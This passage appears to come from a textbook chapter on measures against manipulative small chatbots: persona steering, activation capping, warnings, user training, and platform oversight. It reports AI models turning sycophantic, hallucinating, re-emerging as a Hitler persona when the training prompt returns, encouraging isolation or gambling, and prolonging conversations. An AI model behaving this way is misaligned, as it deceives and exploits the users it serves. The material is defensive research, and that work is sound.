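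In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi compared steering a model during training, called preventative steering, with steering it afterwards. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training had ended. This raised its accuracy on those facts from 6 to 93 percent but also made it more likely to make things up. Preventative steering returned fabrication to its original level and left accuracy at 79 percent, while steering afterwards cut accuracy to 37 percent. In training on harmless medical data, preventative steering hardly affected general knowledge, so a firm could use it as a precaution.

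Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in a later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data designed to instil sycophancy or hallucination (stating invented facts). Without steering, the models scored 89 to 100 percent for the instilled trait. The table gives their scores with the strongest steering.

| Model (all 2024) | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
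|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, and Tang's data taught the trait much more directly. Either difference could explain the weaker results. Steering also changed how the models handled dangerous requests. Steering against hallucination made them much safer, cutting the share of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 61 to 22 percent. Steering against sycophancy raised that share from 8.2 to 11.9 percent on the same model. General knowledge scores barely moved in either case, so a firm that checked only those scores would have missed both changes. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the small changes may be noise.

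*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted usable persona vectors from two more models of this size, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, including one for sycophancy. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits that the standard procedure could not extract. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that many had much less effect when the model moved on to summarising or writing emails. Combining several vectors also made the text less coherent. A firm therefore can't assume that a vector extracted from general questions will control a chatbot during a flirtatious conversation. Reducing a trait isn't always safer either, since attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial peaked at a moderate dose of warmth.

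A suppressed trait may also come back. Inoculation prompting uses the same idea as preventative steering but supplies the trait through the system prompt during training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested it on data that led GPT-4.1 (2025) to identify as Hitler. In nine of ten runs, the persona disappeared when there was no system prompt. When the researchers restored the training prompt, the persona returned in nearly every answer, compared with 31 percent for a model trained without inoculation. A second prompt had a much weaker effect, and preventative steering may not share the problem. Still, a firm should check for the trait with its real system prompt and with the characters its users write.

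### Keeping the chatbot in bounds

Because a firm with an open-weight model can read its activations, it can also intervene during a conversation. The textbook describes activation capping, a method for chatbots that gradually leave their role as an assistant. Let v be a direction of length 1 that points from fictional characters towards the model's normal assistant manner, and p = h · v the model's current position along it. The correction is

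h′ = h − v × min(p − τ, 0)

The formula changes nothing when p is above the threshold τ. If p is 2 and τ is 5, it adds 3v, which raises p to 5. In one test, a distressed simulated user told Llama-3.3-70B (2024) that they didn't want to talk to anyone else. The ordinary model welcomed this and offered to be their only connection, while the capped model warned them against isolating themselves.

Capping needs no retraining, but it suits a homework helper better than a companion. People use Wren because it acts like a teasing old friend, and a cap would make it sound more like an office assistant. The firm could apply the cap only when a user seems distressed, but it would then miss users whose distress goes unnoticed.

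Simpler limits may work as well. An app can recognise a goodbye and answer with a fixed, friendly line. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment suggests that the firm would lose less than a minute and a half of chat each time. The firm should also stop counting messages sent after a goodbye when it trains its reward model.

Time limits are less well supported. The laws and draft laws that require reminders set them at two or three hours, which might help someone who talks to a chatbot all night. But participants in the four-week trial became attached on five to ten minutes a day, so they would never have seen a reminder.

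### Warning and training users

The warning experiment on 150 people used AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate model detects manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested four versions of it.

| Version | Slanted recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning at the moment, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
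| Warning at the moment, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning had a clear effect, and its true benefit could be from about 8 to 28 points. The briefings may also have helped, and a larger trial might show it. The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best, but it gave no detectable extra benefit.

People who saw the dismissible warnings flagged no more messages than the control group and reported no greater awareness of manipulation, but only 13 percent of them chose a hotel that was both more expensive and worse rated, compared with 50 percent of the control group. Participants flagged a chatbot's claims to human memories and feelings more often than any other tactic, yet they followed the advice that came with those claims 73.3 percent of the time. Recognising manipulation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting it,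 so a firm should judge a warning by what people do after seeing it.

False alarms are the main obstacle to using such a tool in a real app. The detector, Llama-3.3-70B, flagged more than a fifth of the messages that the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. In an honest app, nearly all warnings would be wrong, and users would soon learn to ignore them. The tool also influences its users, so somebody has to audit it too.

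Training people in advance avoids the need for a detector. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a game in which players act as a language model. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and then choose the replies that a reward model prefers, so they learn first-hand why a chatbot might flatter. Some of the 274 participants played the game, and the others watched a video on the history of AI. Each then used a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no reason, or recommended a hotel.

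Playing the game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. If half the people would have been persuaded without the game, about 37 percent would be after playing it. The interval runs from a 4 to a 65 percent reduction, so the true effect could be negligible. The test came straight after the game, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Players were also less likely to be persuaded by the honest charity appeal. Among those who paid, players gave more to the charity and less to the swindler than the video group did, but these comparisons cover few people. The game may have made people more discerning or only more reluctant, and Fan and colleagues' data aren't enough to tell which.

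### Hubs, hosts and app stores

Other companies operate between a small model and its users, and each has access to a different part of the application. Model hubs store the weights and add-ons, and can withdraw a model. In 2022 Hugging Face, the largest hub, blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on posts from the message board 4chan, but people had already made copies. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 applies wherever people download the model. It forbids using the model to deceive others and requires deployers to tell users about known dangers of their system, but a firm that never tests its chatbot has no known dangers to disclose.

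A hub would do more good by testing add-ons when developers upload them. It could run the same few hundred simulated conversations on the base model and on each altered version, and publish the difference. This would take a few hours of computing per model. These tests would miss anything that comes from the system prompt, the memory or the selection of replies.

A cloud host that runs the model for its customers processes every prompt, and could require companion apps to provide a test report as a condition of service. A host that only rents out graphics cards normally cannot see the conversations, and many customers choose it for that reason.

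App stores have the most power over a commercial firm because they see the finished product and can remove it. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output from inside the app. User reports work for insults and sexual content, which people notice, but they are a poor defence against manipulation because four in five participants in the AI Watchdog trial never flagged a message. A store could instead repeat the goodbye test on its most popular companion apps every few months.

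### Four kinds of deployer

Whether any of these measures gets used depends on who runs the application.

| Deployer | Typical case | What can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Wants to avoid harm and will pay something to do so | Better rewards, data screening, steering, its own tests |
| Careless | Fine-tunes on user ratings and never checks the result | Safe defaults in training software, tests by hubs and hosts |
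| Commercially conflicted | Knows that a harmful feature raises revenue | App-store audits, regulators, lawsuits |
| Hostile | Sets out to deceive, and runs its own copy | Warnings and training for users, action by the platforms where it posts |

The measures with the best evidence mostly help careful deployers, who need them least. Careless firms may be the easiest to improve. If training software screened data for sycophancy by default, it would change what these firms release even if they never thought about the problem. They don't benefit from the harm, whereas a firm that does would turn the screening off.

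Hostile operators will not adopt these measures. A propagandist with a downloaded model can delete the accuracy check, reverse the steering vector and ignore the licence. Critics can fairly object that voluntary practices miss the people most determined to do damage, and no measure in training or operation solves that problem.

Safeguards could help even if propagandists ignore them, because much of the evidence concerns firms that did not set out to manipulate anyone. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned from thumbs-up ratings to encourage gambling. Chai and Meta trained for engagement because that is how apps grow, and Ibrahim and colleagues' models became less accurate when they were trained to sound friendly. Firms like these also already have an audience, which a propagandist has to win. This argument is convincing for dependence and for manipulation that a chatbot picks up in training.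 It is weaker for political persuasion, where most experiments told the model to persuade, as an operation like CopyCop would.

A firm with a conflict of interest has the users and the means to test its model, but also a reason not to. Anderson and colleagues propose that providers disclose what each mode of a chatbot is optimised for, such as engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. A propagandist would lie about this, but a company with staff, investors and an app-store listing would take a real risk if it trained a companion chatbot to prolong conversations and described it as good for its users.
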